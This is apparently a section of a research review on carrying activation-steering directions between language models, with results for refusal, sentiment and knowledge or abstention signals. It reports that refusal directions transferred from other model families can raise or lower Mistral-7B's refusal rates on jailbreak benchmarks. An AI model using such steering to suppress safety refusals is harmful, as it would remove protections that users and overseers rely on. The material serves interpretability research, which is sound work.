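### An averaged direction for refusal and mood

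Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used anchor prompts instead of a fitted map to transfer directions between models. For each behavior, they computed a direction in each of several models, described it by its cosine similarities with that model's activations on 300 anchor prompts, and averaged these descriptions across models. To steer a new model, they summed its own activations on the anchor prompts, weighted by the averaged similarities.

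They took directions from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models and applied the average to Mistral-7B. The table gives the change in each behavior between the strongest negative and strongest positive push:

| Behavior in Mistral | Averaged direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal rate, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
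| Refusal rate, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

Refusal transferred well, although Kim and Han counted any reply that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled safe as a refusal. For sentiment and emotion, the transferred directions had about half the effect of Mistral's own. Steering had no consistent effect on gender or racial bias. In mathematics, strong steering in any direction, including a random one, cut accuracy from 64% to 15% or less.

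None of the steered behaviors concerned knowledge or uncertainty. One of the ten directions was labeled "factual", but it separated general-knowledge questions from opinion questions, and the researchers used it only for detection. Refusing a harmful request is also different from declining a question because the answer is unknown. A shared refusal direction could come from similar safety training and need not involve any signal of recall.

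The method might also lose a knowledge signal that the models did share. Let the rows of $\hat A$ be the source model's anchor activations, centered and scaled to length 1. If the target were an exact rotation of the source, the method would reconstruct a direction $v$ as the rotated version of

$$\hat A^\top \hat A\, v .$$

This strengthens the parts of $v$ along which the anchors vary a lot and weakens the rest. The anchors suited a refusal direction, since 80 of the 300 came from safety tests. A knowledge direction would be preserved only if the anchors also varied enough in whether the models knew the answers.

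Agreement between model families was also limited. Directions for the same behavior had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. The 0.79 figure is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer to maximize this agreement.

### Flexible maps and rotations

Sadeghi and Becker cite other researchers, including Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who carried steering directions between models with learned maps, either affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) or autoencoders. Success with such a map is weaker evidence of a common geometry than success with a rotation because, as with carried probes, much of the success can come from the two models knowing the same facts. If a linear map predicts model B's activations well from model A's, it turns A's average difference between known and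 unknown questions into something close to B's, whatever B's direction is.

An accurate rotation would produce the same result. But a rotation preserves distances and angles, so it can be accurate only if the two models' geometries already match, whereas a flexible map only needs one model's activations to predict the other's.

Murphy and Brostow provide better evidence of shared geometry because their rotations carried steering directions for words between models. In one experiment, they rotated directions from language models into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B and added them to one half of a picture. The model reported the new object in only that half in 92% of tests. However, these directions raise the probability of particular words, while a knowledge signal has to affect many possible answers.

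A learned map can also match activations without reproducing their effect on behavior. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small neural network to predict one model's activations from another's. For three pairs of models, the predicted activation identified the right question among 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. Inserting it into the target model shifted the output toward the right question in only one pair, where it did so in 23.3% of trials.

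Directions for less common properties may be especially hard to transfer between models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a direction for Czech found in Gemma 2 2B steered that model with 42% accuracy, while one transferred from Gemma 2 9B steered it with 2% accuracy. Directions for more common languages generally transferred better. A weak knowledge signal could be lost in the same way, even between models from one family.

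### A common signal or a common mechanism

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that examples of one model checking its answers and abstaining were useful for training other models in the same family, but models from other families answered too readily after training on them. The researchers suggest that each family represents uncertainty in its own way, which would count against a shared signal. But the examples also reflect what the first model knew. A second model that didn't know the same facts would learn to guess if trained to answer those questions, even if both models had identical knowledge signals.

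The steering results do not much weaken the case that models share a readable signal, though the doubts about question difficulty and abstention labels remain. The case for a common mechanism is much weaker. In most pairs, an "unknown" direction taken from one model raised abstention in the other more than a random direction did, so the models' responses to it probably overlap. But the effect was usually less than 60% of that produced by the target model's own direction, and the researchers did not trace what happened in the later layers.

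A better test would start with a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, excluding abstentions, and map it into the target model with a rotation fitted on neutral text. Adding the direction should make the target abstain more, and adding its reverse should make it abstain less. If the target normally uses the direction to decide whether to answer, removing it should make the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise decline.
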